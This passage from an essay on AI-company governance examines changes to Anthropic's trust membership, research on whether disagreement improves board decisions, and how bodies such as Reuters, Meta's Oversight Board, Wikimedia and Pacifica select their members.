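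The dispute became much more serious in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits. President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. Anthropic said it objected to only two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). The conflict also matters to investors, and appears in the headline of an article on the company's filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and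 Goswami, 2026).

These accusations concern Anthropic's leaders and policies much more than its trustees. Amodei's reply about the politics of Claude's answers doesn't show what the trustees believe either. Showing that an ideology controlled the company through the trust would require finding a decision that the trustees had forced on an unwilling management, and no such decision is publicly known. By the time Hegseth spoke, Robinson had left the trust, and only Shah among the trustees had a known history in the movement's organisations.

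### Why the trust's membership changed

Anthropic presents the change as broadening. In announcing Fontaine's appointment, it wrote that AI would affect everything from global health to international security. It gave similar reasons for valuing Cuéllar's experience in law. Anthropic (2026) reported that Daniela Amodei expected Bernanke to help the company anticipate AI's effects on jobs and economies. This explanation is plausible. National security was one of the trust's intended fields from the start, and Matheny represented it in 2023, so Fontaine partly filled a gap.

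But if the trust were only broadening its membership, it would have kept an expert on AI safety, and it has had none since Christiano left in April 2024. Stubbs may be able to judge technical evidence better than the other trustees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he uses AI tools in his research every day, but his field is the expansion of the universe.

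A second explanation is political caution. A company under attack for its links to effective altruism had reason to want fewer of them, and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism left the trust three months after Sacks's post. According to the announcement, Robinson and Bahl had "concluded their terms", but that does not explain much, because terms last one year and both had served for more than two. Political caution is a poor explanation for the trust's new appointments, though. Fontaine joined before Sacks's post, and Cuéllar, who joined when Robinson left, had served in Democratic administrations and would have been an odd choice for anyone trying to please Trump. Liddell's appointment to the company's board fits this explanation better.

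The trust may also have been trying to reassure investors. In *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, 杨 discusses Bernanke's appointment in the context of Anthropic's disputes with the administration and the Pentagon, and suggests that the company wanted to show sound governance before its listing.

A less flattering explanation is that one elite replaced another. The four newer trustees came from Washington think tanks and Harvard, and people from such places may share assumptions just as effective altruists do. When Dario Amodei welcomed Fontaine, he said he had "long believed" that democracies must keep their lead in AI. Whether it is safer to stay ahead of rival countries or to slow down with them is a question of method, and the trustees ought to hear both sides. If the new trustees all agree with Amodei about it, the trust may now have a narrower range of views on one of its most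 important decisions, even though its members come from a wider range of professions.

The trustees' public statements don't settle this. Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in a forum comment whose perspective the trust reflects. He thought foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented, and loss of control over AI less so. He also noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Bernanke may not fully agree with the book, but he may take effective altruists' greatest fear more seriously than some of them do, even though he is a central banker with no known tie to their movement.

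Broadening is probably the best explanation for the change, helped by a wish to look respectable before the listing. But the broadening is clear only in the trustees' professions. To show that their opinions have broadened too, Anthropic would have to publish more about what the trustees think, or the trustees would have to disagree in public.

Cuéllar's departure raises a different worry, that people who oversee a company may leave to work for it. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that he would join a body with no financial stake in the company, and by August he was working for the company. Simo similarly moved from OpenAI's board to its management. A ban on owning shares does not prevent such moves.

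Christiano's move also shows how few people are available for these roles, since he has served on both companies' mission bodies. Three of the five trustees who have left did so because of another job or a possible conflict with one. Governments, research organisations and the developers themselves all want to hire people who know enough about AI to supervise a leading developer. A mission board that required agreement on forecasts and methods as well as on the goal would have even fewer candidates.

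## Whether a mix of views improves a board's decisions

Letting directors disagree about forecasts and methods makes sense only if their disagreement improves decisions. The evidence that it does is weaker than advocates of diverse boards usually suggest. Little of it comes from boards, and most comes from a disputed theorem, experiments on small groups, and the records of judges and Wikipedia editors.

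### A theorem about finding better answers

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known theoretical argument for diverse groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They modelled people who each have a fixed method for improving on the current answer to a problem. In the model, a team picked at random could beat a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to use similar methods and get stuck at the same answers.

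Two different solvers can do better together than ten copies of the stronger one, as in this example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023). Four possible answers are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One solver can get from the first to the second and from the third to the fourth, but is stuck at the second. Another can only get from the second to the third. If all starting points are equally likely, the first solver does better alone, averaging 0.75 against 0.69. But ten copies of the first solver starting at the worst answer all stop at the second, while the two different solvers together reach the best answer from any starting point.

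The theorem requires strong assumptions. It assumes that all the solvers agree on how good each answer is, so they agree on whether a proposal is an improvement. It also assumes that no solver ever makes an answer worse, and that some solver in the pool can improve any answer that is not the best. Finally, it assumes that the pool contains unlimited copies of each solver and that extra copies add nothing.

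Directors deciding whether to delay an AI model can share a goal and still value the delay differently, which would break the theorem's first assumption. The theorem is therefore about people who think of different options, and it has little bearing on people who disagree over which option is better.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem, once corrected, does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that a group with every kind of solver always succeeds and that copies of a single solver sometimes fail. The theorem also compares groups that no employer or board chooses between. In Thompson's illustration, there are only six kinds of solver. Fifty solvers picked at random will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same one.

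Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which each solver searched 2,000 positions for the highest value by trying three step lengths between 1 and 20. A team of ten randomly chosen solvers beat a team of the ten best individual solvers. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity, because teams built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random team. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and argued that the dispute depends on the definition of diversity.

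Thompson's examples give Singer some support. Hong and Page's measure treats two solvers as completely different if they try the same three steps in a different order, so a team can get the top diversity score with only ten different step lengths. The random team that Thompson lists uses 19 of the 20 possible lengths, while the team of the ten best solvers uses only ten. This wider range of step lengths could well explain why the random team won.

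Even so, the simulation is a poor guide to real decisions. It assigns values to answers at random, so finding a good answer doesn't help locate a better one. When similar answers have similar values, teams of the best performers tend to do better than mixed teams, though a larger stock of methods can restore the mixed teams' advantage. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concluded that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. A board of very able people with similar methods can miss something obvious to an outsider, but this theory doesn't show how often that happens.

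### Experiments with scattered facts

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study groups whose members each know something the others don't. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad. The researchers divided the facts so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. Most students therefore first preferred the wrong candidate, and the group had to pool its facts to see the mistake.

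| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| All three had every fact | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody favored the best candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed, so they mentioned more of the best candidate's strengths. One dissenter was about as useful as three people who all preferred different candidates.

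The benefit of disagreement alone is uncertain, because the estimate comes from only two successes in one condition and twelve in the other. The true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 35 percentage points. Having a member who was right from the start made a larger difference. The students also knew that one candidate was clearly best and that each of them had facts the others lacked, whereas directors seldom know either.

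### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A board whose members agree could ask one of them to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared such devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree, and she describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. The researchers had scripted all the messages. Everyone started out favouring a low sum. Some then read arguments for a high sum from someone who apparently believed them, while others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the real dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

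The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) included a devil's advocate who everyone knew held the view they were arguing. Even this devil's advocate didn't help participants find more or better solutions to a management problem, but an unprompted dissenter with the same script did. Perhaps people stop taking an argument seriously once they know somebody assigned it.

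Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before testing them, but it is hard to attribute the results to those doubts because the scripts were identical. A bigger limitation is that the experiments counted thoughts and solutions, and more of either does not guarantee a better decision. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) comes closer to real organisations because it studied 201 employees and managers, in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this more than a devil's advocate did.

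Devil's advocates are probably still better than nothing. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a research summary by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Real disagreement and devil's advocacy may also work well together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups divide money between two options several times. Groups were less likely to keep backing a losing option if their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. An AI company's board might be similarly tempted to keep backing a very expensive model that does badly in its safety tests.

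### How judges vote in mixed company

American federal appeals courts are a better test than most, because panels of three judges decide real cases and the courts assign judges to panels more or less at random. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) studied 4,958 decisions and 14,874 votes in politically contested areas of law. They used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of each judge's ideology.

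The table shows how often judges voted for the stereotypically liberal side. It leaves out three areas in which party made little or no difference.

| | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic appointee | 45% | 51% | 63% |

On three-judge panels, a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted almost exactly like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees. So the party of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote about as well as the judge's own party did.

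Mixed panels also reached more moderate results. Across all the areas studied, panels of three Republican appointees ruled for the liberal side 34% of the time, and panels of three Democratic appointees did so 61% of the time. On mixed panels, the figure was 39% with a Republican majority and 50% with a Democratic majority, even though either majority could have outvoted the third judge.

Sunstein and colleagues think group polarisation explains part of this. People who agree tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other, because most of the arguments they hear support their shared view, they compare themselves with the rest of the group, and agreement makes them more confident. A lone judge from the other party may also act as a whistleblower, threatening to expose a majority that ignores the law.

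This is good evidence that colleagues affect votes, but it doesn't show that mixed panels decide better, because there is no agreed list of correct rulings. The lone judges may also have joined the majority only because a dissent wasn't worth the effort of writing.

On abortion and capital punishment, judges voted along party lines regardless of who their colleagues were. Some directors' views on whether AI could kill everyone may be just as fixed, in which case adding a colleague who disagrees would add an opposing vote but wouldn't persuade them.

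Later work on the courts suggests that loyalty matters as well as belief. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, found in about 640,000 decisions that a panel's politics were associated with outcomes in types of case that make up about 90% of the total. Cohen and Dehejia (2025), in *Judges Judging Judges*, found that panels from a single party were 3.5 percentage points more likely to overturn a trial judge from the other party. The pattern was similar in cases with no ideological issue, so legal philosophy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the same is true of directors, members of a faction might side with each other even on questions their shared beliefs don't cover.

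Expertise does not stop people from deciding ideologically. In *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, Miller and Curry (2017) found that judges who specialise in an area of law vote more ideologically in that area than other judges do, and that their presence affects how colleagues vote. A board with one or two AI specialists may defer to them even on questions where specialists disagree.

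### Wikipedia's mixed teams

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) compared more than 200,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 to +1 by how much the editor had contributed to liberal and conservative political articles, and measured a team's polarisation by the variance of its members' scores. An algorithm rated each article's quality.

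More polarised teams had better articles, even after the researchers controlled for length, number of edits, number of editors and experience. A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other two subjects. One unit is the whole distance between a team with identical scores and a team divided equally between the two extremes, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the effect is steady along the scale, an increase of 0.1 would raise the odds by about a third for political articles and 7% for science.

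The discussion pages suggest why mixed teams might do better. Members of these teams debated more, had fewer hostile outbursts, cited Wikipedia's rules more often, and covered a slightly narrower range of topics. But editors chose which articles to work on, and an article that is already good may attract serious people from both sides. The political scores are also rough. Among 28 surveyed editors, the scores had a correlation of just 0.35 with the party they said they supported.

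A community that governs itself can also drive out its dissenters. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia, introduced far-right bias and blocked editors who objected. For several years, its article on the Jasenovac concentration camp described the site as a "collection and labor camp". The Serbian edition faced similar threats but largely avoided a takeover.

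Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed people from both communities and concluded that the Croatian edition was a valuable target, had been slow to open its administration to others, and relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. A comparison of two cases can't establish causes, but a self-selecting board could easily have the last two weaknesses.

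### Evidence from companies

Research on companies is closest to the subject but provides much weaker evidence of cause and effect. In *Corporate boards' political ideology diversity and firm performance* (2013), Incheol Kim, Christos Pantzalis and Jung Chul Park used directors' political donations to measure how much their politics differed. Companies with more politically diverse boards performed better and showed fewer signs of managers serving themselves at the owners' expense.

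In *Birds of a Feather* (2014), Jongsub Lee, Kwang Lee and Nandu Nagarajan found that companies had lower valuations when the chief executive and the independent directors shared a political leaning. These companies were also less likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly.

Vyacheslav Fos, Elisabeth Kempf and Margarita Tsoutsoura have since studied top executives instead of directors. They found that executive teams in large American companies had become more partisan, and that shareholders lost money when executives left teams whose politics they didn't share.

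Unlike judges on court panels, directors are not assigned at random, so other factors may explain the studies' results. Well-run companies may search more widely for directors, and a domineering chief executive may both recruit allies and be hard to dismiss. Share price changes around a departure narrow down the timing, but they reflect only what investors expect. All three studies also measure party politics rather than views on AI, and they use financial measures of success.

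*The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles on top managers who disagreed about their company's strategy. On the whole, disagreement damaged the managers' relationships and made them worse at sharing and combining information, and performance suffered.

Poor performance may cause some of the disagreement, since managers of a failing company have more to argue about. But the finding is still a strong reason not to generalise from students who argue for half an hour and never meet again. Directors are somewhere between these students and managers. They work together for years, but they mostly approve and supervise plans that other people carry out, so disagreement probably harms a board less than it harms a management team.

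### Why two blocs differ from a spread of opinions

Jiatao Li and Donald Hambrick studied joint ventures in China in *Factional Groups* (2005). Each parent company in a joint venture typically sends its own managers, so the management group starts with two camps. When the camps differed more in traits such as age and ethnicity, their members had more conflict over the work and more personal friction. They also cooperated less, and the venture did worse. The study measured demographic differences, not beliefs, but a board that gives some seats to a movement and others to investors would have a similar structure.

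An early hidden-profile experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus suggests the same problem. They tried to create groups of four in which two members preferred one wrong answer and two preferred another. Of these groups, 12% found the right answer, compared with 24% of groups in which everyone was meant to prefer the same wrong answer. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences, so the comparison is weak.

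A calculation with invented numbers shows how blocs can waste a board's variety of views. Suppose seven directors vote on a question with a right answer, and any one judgement is right 60% of the time. Members of a bloc share one judgement, and separate judgements are independent.

| Board of seven | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Everyone shares one judgement | 60% |
| A bloc of four and a bloc of three | 60% |
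| Two blocs of three and one independent director | 65% |
| Seven separate judgements | 71% |

A board split into voting blocs of four and three makes the same decisions as a board whose members all share the larger bloc's views, because the larger bloc always wins. Adding dissenters helps only if they can change the result, either by persuading someone or by voting with different colleagues on different questions.

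The calculation leaves out discussion, which blocs also tend to make worse. Members of a bloc can count on each other's support, so they have less need to persuade people than directors with no fixed allies do, and they may look disloyal if they concede a point or change sides. Each side also has a reason to withhold facts that would help the other. On a self-selecting board, the two sides may also fight over new members, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

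### What carries over to an AI company's board

The experiments suggest that a small board needs only one or two real dissenters, not a full range of opinions. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to do the same, even if the challenger is wrong. But the experiments used groups of three or four. A lone dissenter among the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors would get a smaller share of the discussion, so the findings probably apply better to a committee of five.

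A board that meets only a few times a year may also lack the time to benefit from its disagreements. The students who disagreed took 70% longer to decide. In *Minority dissent and team innovation*, De Dreu and West (2001) argued from earlier research that dissent leads to innovation only in teams whose members take a large part in decisions, which is hard for part-time directors. Stopping to recap at each step of a discussion may help a little. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues found that disagreement widened the range of perspectives and recapping helped groups combine them. This result is tentative because the study had only 12 groups in each condition.

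Directors' dependence on management for information is a more serious obstacle. The hidden-profile groups improved by pooling facts that at least one member already had. Directors who all read the same management report have few separate facts to pool, and if the report leaves out a failed safety test, they won't discover it by debating each other.

If a report misleads directors, adding more of them can make the majority less likely to be right. Suppose the report lowers each director's chance of being right from 60% to 40%, and they otherwise judge independently. A majority of seven will then be right only 29% of the time. A mix of views is most useful here if it leads directors to ask management different questions, or to demand evidence from people outside management. For example, a sceptic about AI risk might ask what users would lose from a delay, while a worried director might ask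 to see the raw test results.

The hardest case is a decision that the board can't reverse, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model. The studies report averages over many groups, and a somewhat better average offers little assurance to a board that has only one chance. Moderation doesn't guarantee safety either, since a compromise between halting a release and allowing it might be a short delay that prevents no harm. A board with mixed views is more likely to include a director who notices the danger, but the other directors may well overrule that person. In the pilot experiment, 38% of the groups in which one student preferred the right candidate from the start still chose somebody else.

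## Selection by outsiders as a guard against one-sided boards

Sitting directors have little reason to appoint someone who will often vote against them, so a self-selecting board may never get the one or two dissenters who could improve its decisions. Some organisations have tried to solve this by letting outsiders nominate or elect directors.

How much this helps depends on where the outsiders find candidates. In the earlier illustration, a seven-seat board began unanimous and recruited four times out of five from its members' circles. After ten replacements, people who shared the founders' view still held 80% of the seats. If outsiders filled half the vacancies by open search, that share would fall to 53%. But if the outsiders filled those vacancies from a professional world where four in five candidates agree with the founders, the share would be 82% after ten replacements and about 70%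 in the long run, compared with a long-run share of 20% without outside selection.

### The trustees of Reuters

When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, it set up a separate body, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, to protect its independence. The body's directors, known as trustees, guard five principles, one of which is that Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction".

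The trustees control a single special share, which generally lets them outvote an unapproved buyer who acquires 15% or more of the company. They can also block a sale of the news agency. They do not run the business or elect its board.

Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2024* describes how trustees get their seats. A nomination committee scrutinises candidates and proposes them, and the sitting trustees make the appointment. Trustees serve three-year terms, up to a normal maximum of nine years. The committee includes:

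- two people appointed in consultation with the European Court of Human Rights, historically judges of the court
- two representatives of the Thomson Reuters board
- the chairman and deputy chairman of the trustees
- three people whom the chairman of the trustees appoints
- representatives of press associations in Britain and Australia

If each country's press associations have one seat, the committee has eleven members. The chairman, the deputy and the chairman's three appointees make five, one short of a majority, and either of the company's representatives could supply the sixth vote. A faction would therefore need the chair, not the support of the judges or the press, and the trustees choose the chairman themselves. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that they had picked Stephen Toope, who was already a trustee. A majority of trustees could also reject any candidate the outsiders liked.

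The nomination committee does seem able to change measurable traits of the board, such as gender balance. In The Baron's *Principles and power*, an interview from about 2014, the chairman at the time, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, admitted to "a problem now with gender", as only four of the 16 trustees were women. As chair of the nomination committee, he was looking for candidates himself. Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees* now lists 15 trustees from every inhabited continent, eight of them women. But nearly all of them have held senior posts in large institutions, and the company describes them as "experienced and eminent people". Asking judges and press associations for names probably widens the range of countries and professions more than the range of opinions.

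The trustees' record is mixed. According to Ellemann-Jensen, who heard the story from his predecessor, they once told Rupert Murdoch to sell shares that had taken him past the 15% limit, and he did. But in 2008 they let the Thomson family's company buy Reuters for $17 billion. The family's investment company now owns about 70% of the combined business, which looks very much like one interest. Ellemann-Jensen said the trustees could have refused, but that Reuters would then have continued "down the drain". When the interviewer suggested that the sale showed the trustees were powerless against a deal both sides wanted, he acknowledged that the interviewer had a point.

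The trustees may well have been right, since another of their principles requires Reuters to keep its leading position, and that takes money. But independent selection did not give them another source of money. OpenAI's directors likewise had no alternative to Microsoft's money.

### Staged selection at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on whether particular posts on Facebook and Instagram should stay up. Before it existed, the company consulted the public about its design and, in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), accepted that "Facebook alone should not name the entire board". It still had to start somewhere. The charter that the Oversight Board (2023) publishes sets out a sequence:

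1. The company picks a group of co-chairs.
2. The co-chairs and the company jointly pick the other initial members.
3. After that, a committee of the board selects candidates, whom the company or the public may suggest.
4. At every stage, trustees make the formal appointment.

In May 2020, Facebook announced four co-chairs and 16 more members. Its *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020) said that joint selection would continue until the board had up to 40 members. The board didn't reach 40. In a 2023 statement, the Oversight Board said that 26 worked best in practice, and that Meta was withdrawing from selection because the first terms had ended. The board also renewed 17 of the members appointed in 2020, who can serve until 2029 if they get a third term.

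Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a membership committee with rotating members now interviews candidates and prepares a list. The whole board votes on each candidate. The trustees, acting as managers of the board's company, then have 30 days to appoint or reject those who receive a majority. The staged design has therefore produced a board that selects its own members, subject to a veto by trustees whom Meta selects.

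#### Political spread

The company wanted members with "different perspectives and expertise" and predicted that people would criticise its choices. The board's co-chairs included Michael McConnell, a former federal judge appointed by George W. Bush, and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former Social Democratic prime minister of Denmark. Conservatives objected in particular to Pamela Karlan, a law professor who had testified in favour of impeaching President Trump. Trump reportedly phoned Mark Zuckerberg to complain about her.

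Critics on the left were more concerned that the board had too little power. In September 2020 a group of them launched a rival, the "Real Facebook Oversight Board", because they thought the official one was too slow and too limited. Neither complaint shows that the membership was lopsided. The board's best-known ruling, in May 2021, didn't fully satisfy either side. The board upheld Trump's suspension from Facebook but told the company it could not leave the suspension open-ended.

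But nothing in the selection rules preserves this spread. The bylaws require members from seven regions and do not mention political balance. They treat partisan public statements as a possible conflict of interest, which may help members work together but also makes their opinions harder for outsiders to check.

Under this design, a founder who wanted a one-sided board could get one by choosing co-chairs who agree with each other. The co-chairs would help choose all the other initial members, and those members would choose their successors. Joint selection protects against this only if the co-chairs disagree with the company or among themselves, and are willing to refuse candidates.

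### Community seats at the Wikimedia Foundation

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has 12 board seats. The board fills five itself, one belongs to Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, and volunteers and affiliated groups choose candidates for the other six. *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025) explains that their vote, usually called an election, is legally a recommendation, and the board makes the appointment.

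The Wikimedia Foundation's bylaws used to require community voting. In December 2020 the board voted unanimously to replace this requirement with a vaguer "nomination process", even though Jimmy Wales had argued a month earlier that the board's biggest problem was "a lack of community representation and control".

For several years the change made little difference, because the board kept holding votes and accepting the results. In 2025, 17 people applied for two seats. Twelve were eligible, and the affiliated groups narrowed them to six. In August a newspaper article accused one of the six, Ravan al-Taie, of posting a Hamas symbol and denying rapes committed in the October 7 attacks. She said the article distorted her words and mistranslated her Arabic. Eleven days later, the board's governance committee and the elections committee moved background checks and interviews from after the vote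 to before it. On October 1 the board adopted a new review policy that covered reputational risk, and two days later it removed al-Taie and Lane Rasberry from the ballot.

The board told Rasberry that he lacked experience of collective decision-making on the wikis. He had made about 60,000 edits over more than 15 years. More than 200 people and 20 organisations signed petitions supporting one or both candidates. Many signatories promised to boycott the vote, but turnout roughly kept pace with earlier years. The Signpost, the volunteer newspaper that published the account by Kolbe and colleagues, disclosed that the events involved a member of its team, who took no part in the article.

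The board has a reasonable defence. Its directors are legally responsible for the charity, and checking candidates after a vote could have forced them to overrule the voters, as The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* acknowledges. Two of the three members of the governance committee had come through the community process, so the appointed directors weren't simply shutting out the elected ones. JNS's *Wikimedia Foundation removes anti-Israel board hopeful from ballot* also quotes a researcher who thought people "entangled" in Wikipedia's bias against Israel could not correct it.

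Even so, a board that can write new criteria two days before applying them can keep out almost anyone. James Heilman, whom the board had removed as a trustee about ten years earlier, suggested letting an elected group of volunteers decide who is eligible. The volunteers would sign confidentiality agreements and see the evidence, so outsiders could check the board's reasons without making a candidate's private life public.

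*Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board moved in the opposite direction in July 2026, proposing that candidates need at least two years' recent experience in a listed office. The list includes seats on the boards of the Foundation, its larger affiliates and other sizeable organisations, as well as senior volunteer posts such as "bureaucrat", an editor with extra administrative powers. Ordinary volunteers could not stand. One reader said they would now support almost any active administrator who wanted to become a bureaucrat, to enlarge the pool of future candidates. Another pointed out that it is much easier to become a bureaucrat on some of the several hundred wikis than on others. An organised group could qualify its own candidates by getting them made bureaucrats, though it would have to plan two years ahead. The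 board says it expects to refine the proposal.

### Elections and faction at Pacifica radio

Pacifica owns five left-leaning, listener-supported radio stations in the United States. In 1999 its national board made itself self-selecting, which set off a long fight for control. The activists who won wrote new bylaws (Pacifica Foundation, 2003). In its introduction to the text, the trade paper Current called the result "one of the most complex and democratic governance systems in broadcasting".

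At each Pacifica station, listeners who had donated elected 18 delegates and staff elected six, according to Pacifica Foundation's *Article Four, Delegates, Section 3*, for a total of 120 delegates across five stations. Every January, the delegates at each station chose four delegates, including one staff member, to serve on the national board, under Pacifica Foundation's *Article Five, Board of Directors of the Foundation, Section 3*. Those 20 directors then elected two more from other stations that carried Pacifica's programmes.

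Pacifica's elections gave outsiders nearly complete control, but the resulting board could not make good use of its members' differences. According to a CounterPunch article, the national and local boards "divided into factions which do not work together". A local election supervisor says that Pacifica needs conflict resolution more than elections (*Final Report on the Pacifica 2007 Elections*, in Peters 2021). Another administrator, who had since run dozens of bitterly contested elections elsewhere, said that none had left the same "sense of brutalization".

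Many members also stopped taking part. According to Pacifica Foundation's *Delegate Elections 2012* (2021), the Los Angeles station failed to reach its quorum in 2012, and the Washington station's listener election reached it only because some members sent in blank ballots. Low turnout makes capture easier. If one member in ten votes, a group backed by just over 5% of members can win most of the seats.

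Reformers wanted a smaller Pacifica board. A 2019 plan, which the Pacifica Foundation compared with the existing rules, would have let the board elect six directors and members directly elect only five. It would also have abolished the staff seats. Opponents feared a return to self-selection, and voters rejected a similar plan. A 2021 proposal would have cut the board from 22 members to 15 and lengthened directors' terms from one year to three, according to the Pacifica Foundation's *Voter Guide Pacifica Referendum 2021* (2021). The dispute was still going on in April 2025, when Steinberg (2025), in *New Day Hijacks the Pacifica Radio Network*, accused one faction of a takeover as Pacifica revised its bylaws.

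Pacifica's troubles probably have causes besides its elections. The factions existed before the elections, and according to an article in the San Francisco Bay View, a $3.2 million debt came from a bad contract that an earlier board signed after the September 11 attacks. But the annual contest for national seats must have made the troubles worse, because directors had to keep their supporters happy all year. Wikimedia's volunteers fill only half the seats on its board, and do so less than once a year. Their disputes have mostly been with the board rather than with one another.

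### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of eight people who would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. Google picked all eight members, who included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

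More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding James's removal. They objected to her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and argued that the people she would exclude were among those most at risk from badly designed AI. One of the academics, Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn. On April 4 Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

James's defenders saw this as proof that a technology company's staff would not tolerate a conservative. Her critics thought that appointing someone to an ethics panel meant endorsing that person's ethics. Both sides had a point. A panel without any conservatives would have poorly represented the people who use Google's products, but Google never said publicly what it expected her to contribute on AI, so it was easy to see her appointment as a political favour.

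The episode shows that appointing someone unpopular draws opposition, and that a company can end the opposition by giving up the seat. Google could do this in a blog post because the council was only advisory, and its members had no votes, no fixed legal terms and no power over a product. Employees can't get a corporate director removed in the same way, though OpenAI's staff came close in 2023 by threatening to leave. A company that wants unpopular members to stay past the first week would need to publish its reasons for choosing them and make the members hard to remove.

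### Proposals for AI developers

After Altman's return to OpenAI, the entrepreneur Tom Chavez proposed in The Information that its board include a data ethicist, a philosopher of mind, a neuroscientist, a computer scientist with broad interests and a political strategist. That would be a more varied group than the one OpenAI got, but if the sitting directors make the appointments, they can fill each of those seats with someone who agrees with them.

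In April 2025 OpenAI convened a commission to ask community groups and others how its nonprofit's philanthropy could do the most good. When the commission reported, OpenAI's board thanked the "community leaders and frontline practitioners" who had contributed and promised to keep listening, but did not offer them any part in choosing directors. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities and community groups, sought a more drastic change, asking the state's attorney general to move OpenAI's charitable assets to a nonprofit independent of the company. This would have replaced the people in charge of the money rather than added a few directors to the existing board.

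*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, treats membership as one of five design choices, along with the board's responsibilities, legal structure, decision rules and resources. Google's council illustrates why the other four matter, since it would have had no power even with better members.

The obvious groups to represent at an AI developer all have drawbacks. Safety organisations could nominate a director, but many of them have had the same funder, Open Philanthropy, so critics would probably accuse effective altruists of capturing the board again. Staff know more about the company than any outsider, but if OpenAI's employees had elected a director in November 2023, they would almost certainly have chosen an ally of Altman. Many employees also owned shares. A vote among hundreds of millions of users could have Pacifica's turnout problem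 on a far larger scale.

It might be better to let several bodies that don't share funders or social ties, such as a scientific academy, a consumer group and a court, nominate one director each. Each would probably choose someone from its own circle, but the circles would differ. No leading AI developer has tried this, so the idea rests on the reasoning in the seven-seat illustration and the partial example of Reuters.

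### Who chooses the choosers

| Body | Who proposes members | Who appoints them | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters trustees | A nomination committee with outside members | The sitting trustees | Their predecessors; the chairman fills three of the committee's seats |
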